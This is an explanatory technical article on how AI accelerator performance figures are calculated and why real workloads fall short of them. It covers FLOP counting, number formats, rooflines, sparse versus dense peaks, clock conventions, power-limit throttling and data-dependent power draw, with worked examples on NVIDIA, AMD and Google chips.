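# Peak and sustained performance of AI accelerators: power limits, heat, real workloads and the estimation of effective compute

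## What a FLOP/s figure counts and what can reduce it

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, most of which is the multiplication of large matrices. NVIDIA and AMD sell accelerators called graphics processing units (GPUs), and Google designs its own, called tensor processing units (TPUs). Manufacturers rate these chips in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). Buyers use the rating to compare chips, and analysts multiply it by the number of chips and the time they ran to estimate how much computation went into a model. The rating is a maximum that assumes every arithmetic unit works on every clock cycle, at a clock speed the manufacturer chose. Real programs run below it, sometimes at four-fifths of the rating and sometimes at less than a hundredth.

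### Counting the operations

A FLOP is one addition or multiplication of floating-point numbers, which computers store in a form of scientific notation with a sign, significant digits (the mantissa) and an exponent. Course notes from the University of Washington count the dot product of two ten-element vectors as 20 FLOP, ten for the multiplications and ten for adding each product to a running total. Accelerators multiply and add in one instruction, the fused multiply-add, which computes a × b + c and by convention counts as two FLOP. Some engineers count it as a single "MAC" (multiply-accumulate), which halves the figure for the same chip. According to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *A100*, NVIDIA's ratings count both operations, so the 312 TFLOP/s of the A100, a GPU from 2020, consist of 156 trillion additions and 156 trillion multiplications per second.

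Multiplying a matrix with M rows and K columns by one with K rows and N columns gives a matrix with M × N entries. Each entry is the dot product of a row of the first matrix with a column of the second, which takes K multiply-adds. The total is M × N × K multiply-adds, or 2MNK FLOP, as NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* derives it. For the row (1, 2, 3) and the column (4, 5, 6), the chip computes 0 + 1×4 = 4, then 4 + 2×5 = 14, then 14 + 3×6 = 32, which is six FLOP for one entry. A 2×3 matrix times a 3×2 matrix has four entries, so it takes 24 FLOP. Leaving out the first addition for each entry, which only adds to zero, would give 20, but the difference is negligible when K is in the thousands. Software libraries call the operation GEMM, for general matrix multiplication.

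In a language model, M is usually the number of tokens (word fragments) the chip processes together, K and N are the numbers of inputs and outputs of a layer, and the K × N matrix holds the layer's weights. NVIDIA's *GEMM Profiling Tutorial* works through a model with a layer that processes 15,872 tokens together, with 4,096 inputs and 12,288 outputs per token. The formula gives 1.6 trillion FLOP for this multiplication.

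### Number formats

The operation count 2MNK does not depend on how many bits each number occupies, but the speed does. FP32 uses 32 bits, 23 of them for the mantissa. BF16 keeps FP32's eight exponent bits, and so its range, but has only seven mantissa bits. FP8 uses eight bits. FP4 uses four: one for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the mantissa, which allows only eight magnitudes (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6). That is too coarse for a useful matrix, so in NVIDIA's variant, NVFP4, every group of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor. *Outperforming cuBLAS on NVFP4*, a post on writing fast matrix code, gives the resulting storage as 4.5 bits per number.

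Halving the bits per number roughly doubles a chip's peak FLOP/s. The wiring that feeds the arithmetic units carries a fixed number of bytes per clock cycle, so numbers half the size arrive twice as fast. Multipliers for shorter mantissas also take up much less silicon, so designers can fit more of them. NVIDIA's H100, a GPU from 2022, has a dense peak (one that counts only operations the chip performs) of 989 TFLOP/s in BF16 and 1,979 in FP8.

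The rule does not hold at either end of the range. Plain FP32 arithmetic runs on the H100's general-purpose cores instead of its matrix units, where the peak is only 67 TFLOP/s. At the low-precision end, NVIDIA's *3 Ways NVFP4 Accelerates AI Training and Inference* lists 15 PFLOP/s in FP4 for Blackwell Ultra, the company's 2025 generation, which is three times its FP8 rate.

Lower-precision formats speed up programs by less than they raise the peak. In the tutorial's tests on a B300, a Blackwell Ultra GPU, the matrix multiplications of a five-billion-parameter model ran 1.42 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16, and 1.98 times as fast in FP4. Much of the shortfall is the time spent converting numbers to the smaller format during the run. When NVIDIA converted them before starting the timer, the speedups rose to 1.83 and 3.48.

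### The parts of a chip

Peak FLOP/s is the number of matrix units, times the operations each does per clock cycle, times the clock speed, which for the H100's rating is about 1.8 billion cycles per second. The post *Outperforming cuBLAS on H100* lists the specifications of the server version of that GPU, the H100 SXM. It has 132 processing blocks ("streaming multiprocessors") with four matrix units each, or 528 in total. Each block has 256 KB of its own very fast memory, and all of them share a 50 MB cache. The 80 GB main memory sits beside the processor and exchanges data with it at 3.35 terabytes per second, which is the memory bandwidth.

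Only work expressed as matrix multiplication can reach that peak. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* gives the element-by-element addition of two matrices as an example of work that runs on the general-purpose cores instead. The board also has a power limit, which is 700 watts for the H100 SXM. When the chip would otherwise draw more, its firmware lowers the clock, which reduces the FLOP/s.

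### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline

Arithmetic needs data, and the data comes from main memory at a limited rate. Divide the FLOP in a piece of work by the bytes it moves to and from main memory, and the result is its arithmetic intensity, in FLOP per byte. Multiply the intensity by the memory bandwidth and you have the fastest rate at which memory can keep the arithmetic supplied. So:

**attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)**

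Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008) proposed this formula in *Roofline* for the multicore processors of their day. The name comes from the shape of the graph, where attainable speed rises with intensity until it reaches a flat roof at the peak. The slope meets the roof at an intensity equal to peak divided by bandwidth, which for the H100 in BF16 is 989 ÷ 3.35, or about 295 FLOP per byte. Work to the left of this point is memory-bound, and work to the right is compute-bound.

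A BF16 number takes two bytes, so a matrix multiplication that reads both inputs once and writes its output once moves 2(MK + KN + MN) bytes. Its intensity is therefore MNK ÷ (MK + KN + MN). NVIDIA applies this formula to two multiplications on the V100, a GPU from 2017. The same two examples are also useful for the H100.

- **Above the corner.** With M, N and K all equal to 8,192, the chip does 1.10 trillion FLOP on 403 MB of data, an intensity of 2,730. Memory could keep up with about 9,100 TFLOP/s, nine times what the matrix units can do, so the limit is the peak of 989.
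- **Below the corner.** Cut N to 128 and leave the rest alone. The work shrinks to 17.2 billion FLOP, but the chip still has to load the whole 8,192 × 8,192 matrix, and now uses each of its numbers 128 times instead of 8,192 times. The intensity is 124, and 124 × 3.35 gives 416 TFLOP/s, or 42% of peak.

On the V100, whose corner lies at 139 FLOP per byte, the narrow multiplication could still reach 89% of peak. The program is the same on both chips, but the newer chip's arithmetic speed increased by a larger factor than its memory bandwidth. Williams and colleagues had already seen the corner move from 1.0 to 4.4 FLOP per byte between two generations of AMD's Opteron processor.

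For language models, the formula reduces to a rule of thumb. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, shows that the intensity in BF16 is close to the number of tokens in the batch when that number is small compared with the layer's input and output sizes. A GPU then needs roughly 300 tokens at a time to be compute-bound. Switching everything to an 8-bit format barely changes that threshold, because it halves the bytes and doubles the peak. With a single token, the intensity drops below 1, and an H100 cannot exceed 3.35 TFLOP/s, a third of one per cent of its peak.

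The three kinds of work an accelerator does for a language model differ mostly in how much arithmetic they do per byte read from memory. Training runs whole sequences of tokens forward through the model and then backward to compute corrections to the weights, at about six FLOP per weight per token. Prefill, the first stage of answering a user, runs the whole prompt forward at once, at about two FLOP per weight per token. Decode then writes the answer one token at a time, also at about two FLOP per weight per token, but has to read the weights from memory again for every step. Serving many users together spreads each read of the weights over more tokens. It helps much less with attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones, because every user's stored text is different. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* finds that attention is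 limited by compute rather than memory bandwidth in training and prefill once sequences are a few hundred tokens long, but never in decode.

The roofline is an optimistic upper bound because it assumes that the chip loads data and computes at the same time with perfect overlap. In the narrow multiplication above, loading takes 41 microseconds and arithmetic takes 17, so the true time is between 41 microseconds (full overlap) and 58 (no overlap). NVIDIA also cautions that programs often read the same input more than once, which lowers the real intensity, and that a job too small to occupy all the processing blocks runs slowly whatever its intensity.

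### From the peak down to a months-long average

The best measured matmul rate is lower than the peak. Testers find it by timing matrix multiplications of many shapes and keeping the fastest rate. In *Posts by Evan Masters*, on AMD's blog, Masters calls it max-achievable FLOPs, or MAF. According to How To Scale Your Model, the H100 and the newer B200 can usually achieve 80–85% of peak, and TPUs closer to 95%. Since a model's layers seldom have the best shape, Masters added another measure in October 2026, typical attained FLOPs, which is the average over a set of multiplications chosen before testing.

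A benchmark can also use the matrix shapes of a particular model. In the five-billion-parameter example, training requires twelve large matrix multiplications in each of the model's 24 layers, four in the forward pass and eight in the backward pass, for a total of 19.17 trillion FLOP per layer. The B300 completed one layer's multiplications in 12.758 milliseconds in BF16, a rate of 1,500 TFLOP/s.

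A whole training or serving job runs even slower, because it includes memory-bound steps and time spent waiting for other chips. Its rate as a share of peak is called model FLOPs utilization (MFU). Blockchain News reports NVIDIA benchmarks for training Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on the GB300, a version of Blackwell Ultra with a somewhat higher peak than the B300. Each GPU reached 2,103 TFLOP/s in FP8 and 3,633 TFLOP/s in the FP4 run. The FP4 rate is 24% of the FP4 peak, but this understates utilization because NVIDIA used FP4 only in the feed-forward layers and kept the attention block in higher precision.

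The last figure is the average FLOP/s over the months that a large project occupies its chips, including failures, restarts and idle days. The final row of the table is based on the illustrative assumption that these take up a tenth of the time.

| Rate | Blackwell Ultra example | Share of peak in that format |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | 2,250 TFLOP/s (B300, BF16) | 100% |
| Best measured matmul rate | about 1,770 TFLOP/s (B300, BF16) | 79% |
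| One model's matrix multiplications | about 1,500 TFLOP/s (B300, BF16) | 67% |
| Whole training job | 2,103 TFLOP/s (GB300, FP8, peak 5,000) | 42% |
| Average over months | about 1,890 TFLOP/s (GB300, FP8, a tenth of the time lost) | 38% |

The rows mix two formats and two versions of the chip, so the percentages are only a rough guide to the size of each step.

The "GPU utilization" that monitoring tools display is the share of recent time in which at least one program was running on the chip, however few of the arithmetic units it used. A GPU decoding for a single user can therefore show 100% while doing less than 1% of its peak FLOP/s. AMD's *Understanding GPU performance* defines the profiling term "active cycles" as the percentage of cycles with at least one instruction executing, so that measure has the same weakness.

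## Recomputing the peak figure on a spec sheet

Manufacturers calculate the peak of a chip from its design. AMD labels the ratings of the MI455X, its 2026 GPU, "peak theoretical" and credits them to calculations by its own performance laboratory. Anyone can repeat such a calculation with the formula from the previous section:

**peak FLOP/s = matrix units × FLOP per unit per cycle × clock speed**

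The H100 SXM has 528 tensor cores, NVIDIA's name for its matrix units. In BF16, each core completes 512 fused multiply-adds per cycle, or 1,024 FLOP, so the whole chip does 540,672 FLOP per cycle. At 1.83 billion cycles per second, that makes 989.4 TFLOP/s, which NVIDIA rounds to 989. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn et al., 2026) gets the same answer by counting processing blocks: 132 blocks × 4,096 FLOP per cycle × 1,830 MHz.

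Any of the three inputs is easy to get wrong. The full H100 design has 144 blocks, but NVIDIA sells the chip with 132 of them active. Counting all 144 gives 576 tensor cores and 1,079 TFLOP/s, which is 9% too high. The H100's general maximum clock is 1,980 MHz, but Pedersen and colleagues at NVIDIA explain that the tensor cores run at no more than 1,830 MHz in BF16, FP16, FP8 and TF32 (a 19-bit format). Using 1,980 MHz gives 1,070 TFLOP/s.

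The remaining input, FLOP per cycle, is easy to confuse with FLOP per instruction. *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* (2026), by the cloud provider Verda, uses FLOP per instruction in the formula, which works only if every instruction finishes in one cycle. On the V100, one matrix instruction performed 8,192 FLOP to multiply a 16 × 16 × 16 tile and kept the hardware busy for several cycles.

FLOP per unit per cycle is nearly always a power of two, so dividing the published peak by the number of units and the clock is a way to check those two inputs. For the H100, 528 units and 1,830 MHz give 1,024. With 1,980 MHz the result is 946, a sign that the clock or the unit count is wrong.

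### Newer chips

Each GPU in NVIDIA's GB200, a Blackwell server module, has 148 active blocks that each do 8,192 FLOP per cycle in BF16. Pedersen and colleagues found no public document listing a separate tensor-core clock for these chips, so they used the general boost clock of 2,062 MHz. Multiplying the three figures gives 2,500 TFLOP/s, which matches the published rating.

For Blackwell Ultra, the 2025 successor, the formula is more useful for estimating the clock, because the NVIDIA article that lists the chip's 640 tensor cores doesn't give one. If each core still does 2,048 FLOP per cycle in BF16, a peak of 2,500 TFLOP/s implies 1.91 GHz. But 640 is the count for the full design, and if NVIDIA sold the chip with only 148 of its 160 blocks active, as in the GB200, the implied clock would be 2.06 GHz. Without the active count, the clock is uncertain by about 8%.

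AMD's MI355X, also from 2025, has 256 compute units and a listed peak clock of 2,400 MHz. Tom's Hardware's *Inside the Instinct MI355X*, which covers a talk by one of the chip's designers, gives 8,192 FLOP per cycle in FP8 for each compute unit. Multiplying the three figures gives a peak of 5,033 TFLOP/s in FP8, and the BF16 peak is half that.

The MI455X keeps the same number of blocks and the same 2,400 MHz clock, but AMD made each block wider. ServeTheHome reports four times as many operations per clock in FP8 and FP4. That raises the FP8 rate to 32,768 FLOP per block per cycle and the chip's FP8 peak to 20.13 PFLOP/s, exactly AMD's figure. In BF16 the width only doubled, for a peak of 5.03 PFLOP/s. FP8 is therefore four times as fast as BF16 on this chip, so the usual rule that halving the bits doubles the speed does not hold here.

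The formula also works for accelerators that are not GPUs. Google's TPU v5e, from 2023, has four matrix units, each a grid of 128 × 128 multiply-add cells. One unit does 32,768 FLOP per cycle, and the four units together reach 197 TFLOP/s in BF16 at 1.5 GHz.

| Chip | Matrix units | BF16 FLOP per unit per cycle | Clock | Dense BF16 peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 432 | 512 | 1.41 GHz | 312 TFLOP/s |
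| NVIDIA H100 SXM | 528 | 1,024 | 1.83 GHz | 989 TFLOP/s |
| NVIDIA GB200 (per GPU) | 592 | 2,048 | 2.062 GHz | 2,500 TFLOP/s |
| AMD MI300X | 1,216 | 512 | 2.1 GHz | 1,307 TFLOP/s |
| AMD MI355X | 1,024 | 1,024 | 2.4 GHz | 2,517 TFLOP/s |
| AMD MI455X | 1,024 | 2,048 | 2.4 GHz | 5,033 TFLOP/s |
| Google TPU v5e | 4 | 32,768 | 1.5 GHz | 197 TFLOP/s |

Unit counts are a poor way to compare chips from different manufacturers. According to Chips and Cheese's *AMD’s CDNA 4 Architecture Announcement*, a Blackwell block does twice as much 8-bit and 16-bit matrix work per cycle as an MI355X compute unit. AMD makes up for this with more units and a higher clock, so the two chips' peak BF16 figures are within 1% of each other.

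### Dense or sparse

Multiplying by zero adds nothing to a sum, so a chip can skip the operation. Take the weights (3, 0, −1, 0) and the inputs (2, 5, 4, 7). A dense calculation performs four multiply-adds, or eight FLOP, and gets 6 + 0 − 4 + 0 = 2. A chip with sparsity support performs only the two multiply-adds with nonzero weights, in half the time. The sparse peak still counts all eight FLOP, so it is twice the dense peak, although the arithmetic units work no faster.

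AMD's white paper on the MI300X, its 2023 GPU, explains how sparsity raises the peak figure. At least two values in every group of four must be zero. The chip then works on a compact version that holds only the other values and their original positions. For FP8, this raises the count from 4,096 to about 8,000 operations per cycle for each compute unit.

A language model trained in the usual way has hardly any weights that are exactly zero, so to use the sparse peak its developers would have to remove half the weights in this regular pattern, at some risk to quality, and few do. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, do not qualify for the sparse peak either, because leaving some experts unused does not put zeros inside the matrices of the others. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) gives this reason for using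 the dense peak.

The dense figure is the right one for nearly all estimates, but it can be hard to spot. NVIDIA's data sheet for the H100 lists 1,979 TFLOP/s in BF16, with an asterisk to mark the sparse figures. The dense FP8 peak is also 1,979, so a reader who has seen that number elsewhere may mistake the sparse BF16 figure for a dense one. NVIDIA's page for the DGX B300, a server with eight Blackwell Ultra GPUs, lists FP4 performance as 144 and 108 PFLOP/s, but there the asterisk marks the smaller, dense figure.

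The sparse peak is not always double the dense one. In NVFP4, NVIDIA lists 10 PFLOP/s dense and 20 sparse for a single Blackwell GPU, but 15 dense and 20 sparse for the newer Blackwell Ultra. Halving the sparse figure for Blackwell Ultra would therefore understate its dense peak by a third.

Comparisons between chip generations often mix number formats and sparsity assumptions. In its data sheet for the MI300X, AMD advertises 13.7 times the peak performance of the older MI250X. This compares the new chip's sparse FP8 rate of 5,230 TFLOP/s with the old chip's dense FP16 rate of 383 TFLOP/s. With dense FP16 on both sides, the ratio is 3.4. The remaining factor of four comes from the smaller number format and sparsity, each of which doubles the peak rate.

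### Number format

"FP32" is the format label most likely to mislead, because a GPU can run an FP32 program in two ways. True FP32 arithmetic runs on the general-purpose cores, which peak at 19.5 TFLOP/s on an A100. With a common setting in PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, the A100 shortens the inputs to TF32 and multiplies them on its tensor cores, which peak at 156 TFLOP/s, eight times as high.

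*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) lists 156 TFLOP/s for the A100 under the heading FP32 and explains that this is the tensor-core rate. For the L4, a small NVIDIA card, the same table lists 30.3 TFLOP/s, a quarter of the chip's FP16 rate. On tensor cores, TF32 normally runs at half the FP16 rate, so 30.3 appears to be the rate for the general-purpose cores. If so, L4 utilization calculated from it would be twice the correct value.

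### Board variant and power configuration

NVIDIA sold the H100 both as an SXM module, which sits on a dedicated server board, and as a PCIe card for an ordinary expansion slot. Halving the sparse figures in the data sheet gives 989 TFLOP/s in BF16 for the module and 756 for the card, which has fewer active compute blocks and a lower clock. Both are called H100, and an estimate that assumes modules for a cluster of cards overstates peak BF16 performance by 31%.

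Variants of newer chips differ mostly in their power limits. Verda lists the Blackwell Ultra GPU in the GB300 at 2.5 PFLOP/s in BF16 with a power limit of 1.4 kilowatts, and the B300 at 2.25 PFLOP/s with a limit of 1.1 kilowatts. If both have the same number of active units, the formula implies that the B300's clock is 10% lower.

Secondary tables need checking too. Verda gives 2.25 PFLOP/s for the GPU in the GB200 as well, but Pedersen and colleagues derived 2.5 PFLOP/s. The higher figure is more credible because it follows both from the block count and boost clock and from NVIDIA's total for a full rack.

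A manufacturer's own documents can give different clock speeds for the same chip. AMD (2025) lists 2,200 MHz in a brochure for its eight-GPU MI355X platform, but the product page lists 2,400 MHz. The power-of-two check shows which clock speed the rating uses. The published FP4 peak is 10.1 PFLOP/s, which with 256 compute units at 2,400 MHz works out to 16,384 (2¹⁴) FLOP per unit per cycle, allowing for rounding. At 2,200 MHz, each unit would have to perform about 17,900 FLOP per cycle, which no plausible design provides.

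### Which clock

A GPU has a base clock, which it should hold under ordinary heavy load, and a higher boost clock, which it reaches when power and temperature allow. Data sheets use the boost clock to calculate peak performance, but other tools may not. In the NVIDIA forum thread *Discrepancy in Tensor Core FP16 Performance Ceiling on H100 SXM*, a user asked why NVIDIA's profiler, a program that measures how code uses the chip, put the ceiling of its roofline chart at around 700 TFLOP/s when the data sheet listed a much higher figure. The user suspected that the software had mistaken the SXM module for the PCIe card.

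According to the reply, the gap came from the clock. By default, the profiler holds the chip at its base clock so that results stay consistent when it runs the same code several times. The clock in the user's report was 1.39 GHz, and the formula gives about 750 TFLOP/s at that speed.

Supercomputer rankings show what this choice can do to a reported efficiency. The TOP500 list ranks machines by HPL, a benchmark that solves a large system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Each entry has a measured speed, Rmax, and a theoretical peak, Rpeak, and many readers divide the first by the second to judge how well the machine performs. The submitter decides how to calculate Rpeak, and for machines built on the A100 there were three clocks to choose from:

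- **1,410 MHz** is the boost clock, which NVIDIA's data sheet uses. In 64-bit arithmetic it gives 9.75 TFLOP/s per GPU.
- **1,305 MHz** is the clock that the A100 could sustain at its power limit while running HPL. NVIDIA used it for its own entries, and it gives 9.02 TFLOP/s.
- **1,095 MHz** is the base clock, which the supercomputer manufacturer HPE/Cray used, and it gives 7.57 TFLOP/s.

Suppose that a GPU sustains 6.5 TFLOP/s on HPL. Its efficiency is 67% by the first convention, 72% by the second and 86% by the third. Using the base clock lowers the stated peak and so raises the calculated efficiency, even though the hardware and program are the same. Two efficiencies from the list are comparable only if both submitters used the same clock to calculate peak.

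The computer architect Dan Ernst distinguishes between an architectural peak and a power-constrained peak. The architectural peak is the most the design could do with every unit busy at the maximum clock, which is 1,410 MHz for the A100. The power-constrained peak also assumes that every unit is busy, but at the clock the chip can hold at its power limit, as in NVIDIA's figure of 1,305 MHz for the A100. The base clock fits neither definition exactly, because it is a specification and the chip may run faster.

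An H100's peak at its actual clock speed can be far below its rated peak. Pedersen and colleagues sampled an H100's clock 1,000 times per second while it multiplied 16,384 × 16,384 matrices in BF16. The clock ranged from 1,201 to 1,558 MHz and averaged 1,352 MHz. At that average, the formula gives 731 TFLOP/s, or 74% of the rating, before any loss from idle units.

Manufacturers still have good reasons to quote the architectural peak. Anyone can reproduce it from the unit count and clock without buying a chip. A power-constrained peak depends on the program, the cooling and the individual chip, so it needs an agreed test, and AMD's maximum-achievable figure is an attempt at one. Legal thresholds for chip performance also need a number that does not change with the test. Chips can run at the boost clock in practice, because a short burst of arithmetic can finish before the chip reaches its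 power limit, and light work that leaves many units waiting for data may never reach it.

The architectural peak does not account for differences in power. The MI355X draws 1.4 times as much power as the MI350X for a rating less than 10% higher. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, expected the real gap to exceed 10% in *AMD Advancing AI MI350X and MI400 UALoE72 MI500 UAL256*, because neither AMD's nor NVIDIA's chips hold their peak clock in real workloads and the board with more power should stay closer to its peak. A buyer who compared only the peaks would see little reason to pay for the extra power.

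### The peak as a denominator

Researchers have to make all these choices before they can calculate utilization, and recent papers make them differently. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the company's language model Beam, uses 2,250 TFLOP/s, the dense BF16 peak of a "B300 Max-Q" (Max-Q is NVIDIA's term for a power-saving configuration). *Supercharging Olmo-core* uses the same number for the B300.

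*Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Hu, 2026) uses 2,500 TFLOP/s for a GB200 GPU, derived from the rating of a whole rack. NVIDIA rates a rack of 72 GPUs at 360 PFLOP/s in sparse BF16. Half of this is 180 PFLOP/s dense, and dividing by 72 gives 2.5 PFLOP/s per GPU. The result agrees with the calculation from blocks and clock, which is good evidence for both.

The choice of peak figure changes the calculated utilization. Hu's BF16 training run reached 18,812 tokens per second per GPU, and each token required 57.9 billion FLOP, so the GPU sustained 1,090 TFLOP/s. That is 43.6% of a 2,500 TFLOP/s peak, but 48.4% of the 2,250 TFLOP/s that Verda lists for the same chip.

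The number format used for the peak matters even more. Both Hu and the Olmo-core paper use the BF16 peak even for lower-precision runs, so that all runs share one scale, and both state this clearly. Hu's fastest FP4 run reached 87.7% on that scale. Measured against the dense FP4 peak of 10 PFLOP/s, the same run reached 22%. The first figure is useful for comparing training speeds, but it is four times too high as a measure of how fully the run used the FP4 hardware.

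### A checklist for spec sheets

1. Identify the exact product, including the board (SXM, PCIe or rack module) and its power limit. If the figure is for a server or rack, divide it by the number of GPUs.
2. Look for an asterisk, a footnote or the words "with sparsity". Take the dense figure if there is one, and halve the sparse figure only after checking that the ratio is two for that chip and format.
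3. Choose the format in which the program does most of its matrix multiplication, and confirm that the rate is for the matrix units.
4. Find the number of active units and the clock for those units. Recompute the peak, and check that the FLOP per unit per cycle is a power of two.
5. Write the clock next to the result, and note whether it is the boost clock, the base clock or one that somebody measured under load.

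## Finding the clock speed a chip holds within its power limit

The H100's rating is based on a clock of 1,830 MHz, but the chip that Pedersen and colleagues tested averaged 1,352 MHz on large matrix multiplications. The power limit causes most drops like this. A short equation for a chip's power explains why the clock falls and roughly how far.

### Where the power goes

Chips use power in two ways. Static power comes from current that leaks through transistors even when none of them switches, and it rises with temperature. Dynamic power is the power used for switching. Every wire and transistor gate has some capacitance, meaning it takes charge to raise its voltage. Turning a bit from 0 to 1 charges some of these wires and gates, which takes energy equal to their capacitance times the square of the voltage. By the time the bit returns to 0, all of that energy has become heat.

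Only some of the wires change in any one clock cycle, and the fraction that does is the activity. Multiplying the energy per cycle by the number of cycles per second gives:

**power = static power + activity × capacitance × voltage² × clock speed**

The chip's design fixes the capacitance, and the program and its data determine the activity, so the firmware can adjust only the voltage and the clock. A faster clock generally requires a higher voltage, because transistors must finish switching before the next cycle begins, and they switch faster at a higher voltage.

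Dynamic power is proportional to the voltage squared times the clock. If the voltage has to rise in proportion to the clock, power rises with the cube of the clock, so the highest clock the chip can hold is proportional to the cube root of its power budget. This relation holds only down to the voltage floor, the lowest voltage at which the transistors work reliably. To reduce power further, the firmware can only lower the clock, and power falls in proportion to it.

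Suppose an accelerator draws 700 watts at 1,800 MHz, of which 100 watts go to leakage and memory and do not depend on the clock. If its operator lowers the limit to 460 watts, dynamic power has to fall from 600 watts to 360, or 60% of what it was. If the voltage can drop in proportion to the clock, the chip runs at about 1,520 MHz, which is 84% of its original clock (the cube root of 0.6). If the voltage is already at its floor, the clock falls to 60%, or 1,080 MHz. If the voltage reaches its floor at 1,620 MHz, the clock falls to about 1,330 MHz.

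The H100's spec-sheet clock of 1,830 MHz is 35% higher than 1,352 MHz. By the same reasoning, running that multiplication at the spec-sheet clock would take between 1.35 and 2.5 times the dynamic power the chip has.

Real chips fall between the two cases. Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era*, ran 64-bit matrix multiplications on 16 H100s and 16 H200s at power limits from 200 to 700 watts, with 50 runs per GPU at each setting. Speed was proportional to the clock on both chips. Raising the limit from 500 to 700 watts made the chips about 21% faster, with each extra 100 watts adding about 10%. With 100 watts set aside as before, dynamic power rose by half, which would give a gain of 14% under the cube-root rule and 50% under proportional scaling.

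### How the firmware holds the limit

The firmware does not solve this equation. It measures the power and adjusts the clock until the two agree, in a loop:

1. Sensors on the board measure the power that the whole GPU draws, including its memory.
2. The firmware compares the reading with the power limit. This is normally the figure on the spec sheet, but an administrator can set a lower one with NVIDIA's command-line tool, nvidia-smi.
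3. If the draw is too high, the firmware lowers the clock of the processing blocks, and the voltage where there is room. If the draw is below the limit, it raises the clock again, up to the maximum.
4. The driver records the reason for the lower clock. For the power limit, nvidia-smi displays "SW Power Cap".

The loop never settles on one exact value, which is why the clock in Pedersen and colleagues' test kept moving.

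In the NVIDIA forum thread *Power throttling observed with GPU stress test that calls cublas*, a user ran back-to-back matrix multiplications on an A10, a smaller data-centre GPU. The clock dropped below 1,000 MHz and nvidia-smi reported the power cap. The user asked how anyone could be sure of reaching the peak if even an optimized library caused this. Replies said there was no guarantee, and that large multiplications push many GPUs into their power limit. Another contributor said a GPU draws the most power on a mix of heavy arithmetic and moderate memory traffic, which large matrix multiplications come close to.

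The firmware lowers only the compute clock. In Ujeniya and colleagues' tests, the memory clock stayed at 1,593 MHz on the H100 and 3,201 MHz on the H200 at every power limit. The arithmetic units therefore have only the power that memory doesn't use. The two GPUs have the same compute units and the same 700-watt limit, but the H200's memory is about twice as fast and drew up to about 220 watts in tests that mostly moved data, compared with about 120 for the H100's. As a result, the H200 was slightly slower than the H100 at 64-bit matrix multiplication under the same limit, even though it is newer and has the same peak performance.

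A chip can exceed a very low power limit. With the limit at 200 watts, the H200 drew about 250 watts in the data-moving test. Its clock had already dropped to the minimum of 345 MHz, so the firmware could not lower it further. *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026) reports that AMD's MI300X did not reliably stay within limits below 400 watts. Anyone testing a chip at a reduced limit should record its actual power draw as well as the limit.

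### The H100 PCIe that ran at half its rating

A second forum thread, *H100 PCIe hgemm cannot reach peak performance*, gives enough numbers to test this account. The user multiplied FP16 matrices on the card version of the H100, which has a peak of 756 TFLOP/s and a power limit of 350 watts. Three programs reached no more than about 400 TFLOP/s, with the card drawing 350 watts and running at about 1 GHz and about 60 °C. When the user filled the matrices with zeros, the clock rose to 1.75 GHz and the speed to over 700 TFLOP/s.

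The card has 114 active processing blocks, so it can do 466,944 FLOP per cycle. At 1 GHz that makes 467 TFLOP/s, and the measured 400 TFLOP/s is 86% of that. The low clock explains most of the shortfall, and the remaining 14% is normal for a well-written multiplication. The card was working properly, though the user had feared it was faulty. The reply in the thread also attributes the shortfall to the power limit and notes that the data can affect how much power the GPU draws.

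Comparing the card with the SXM version of the H100 gives a rough check on the cube-root rule. If memory and leakage take 100 watts on each board, the card has 2.2 watts left per processing block and the 700-watt SXM module has 4.5. The ratio is 0.48, and its cube root is 0.78. Pedersen and colleagues measured 1,352 MHz on the module, so the rule predicts about 1,060 MHz for the card, while proportional scaling predicts about 650. The user saw about 1,000. The two tests ran different programs, so the agreement may be partly luck, but the cube-root rule is clearly the better guide here.

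### Why the numbers in the matrices matter

Multiplying by zero takes as many cycles as multiplying by any other number, unless the chip uses the sparsity feature, but it changes the activity term in the power equation. A wire uses dynamic power only when its bit changes, so the power used depends on how many bits change from one number to the next.

BF16 stores 1.0 as 0 01111111 0000000 (sign, exponent, mantissa) and −2.0 as 1 10000000 0000000. If a multiplier receives 1.0 and then −2.0, nine of the 16 input bits flip. If it receives 2.0 and then 3.0, one flips, and if it receives 1.0 twice, none do. Similar flips happen in the registers and caches and inside the multiplier, in thousands of units at once.

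Researchers found the effect on ordinary processors first. In *DGEMM performance is data-dependent*, Cornebize and Legrand (2019) traced errors in their predictions of a supercomputer benchmark's run time to the contents of their test matrices. They ran 64-bit multiplications of 2,048 × 2,048 matrices on every core of several Intel machines, filling the matrices in three ways. Random values gave the slowest runs and the lowest clocks, a single repeated value gave the fastest runs, and a steadily increasing sequence fell in between.

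The middle result counted against two other explanations. A small cache that stored the results of frequent operations, or an operating-system feature that merges identical blocks of memory, would have sped up the run with the repeated value but not the run with the sequence. Cornebize and Legrand tested the bit-flip explanation directly by generating random numbers and forcing some of the lower mantissa bits to be the same in every number. The more bits the numbers shared, the higher the clock and the shorter the run. The effect appeared on five of the nine clusters they tried, and they could not explain why it was absent on the other four.

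In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022) measured the power an A100 GPU with a 400-watt limit drew while multiplying 16,384 × 16,384 matrices of 64-bit numbers 100 times. When every element of a matrix had the same value, the GPU drew 239 watts on average and reached 19.4 TFLOP/s. With random numbers it drew 398 watts, 67% more, and reached 18.6 TFLOP/s, about 4% less.

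They also tried matrices that were half zeros. When the zeros were spread evenly among random numbers, the GPU drew as much power as with fully random matrices. Power depended more on how often the values changed from one row or column to the next than on the values themselves.

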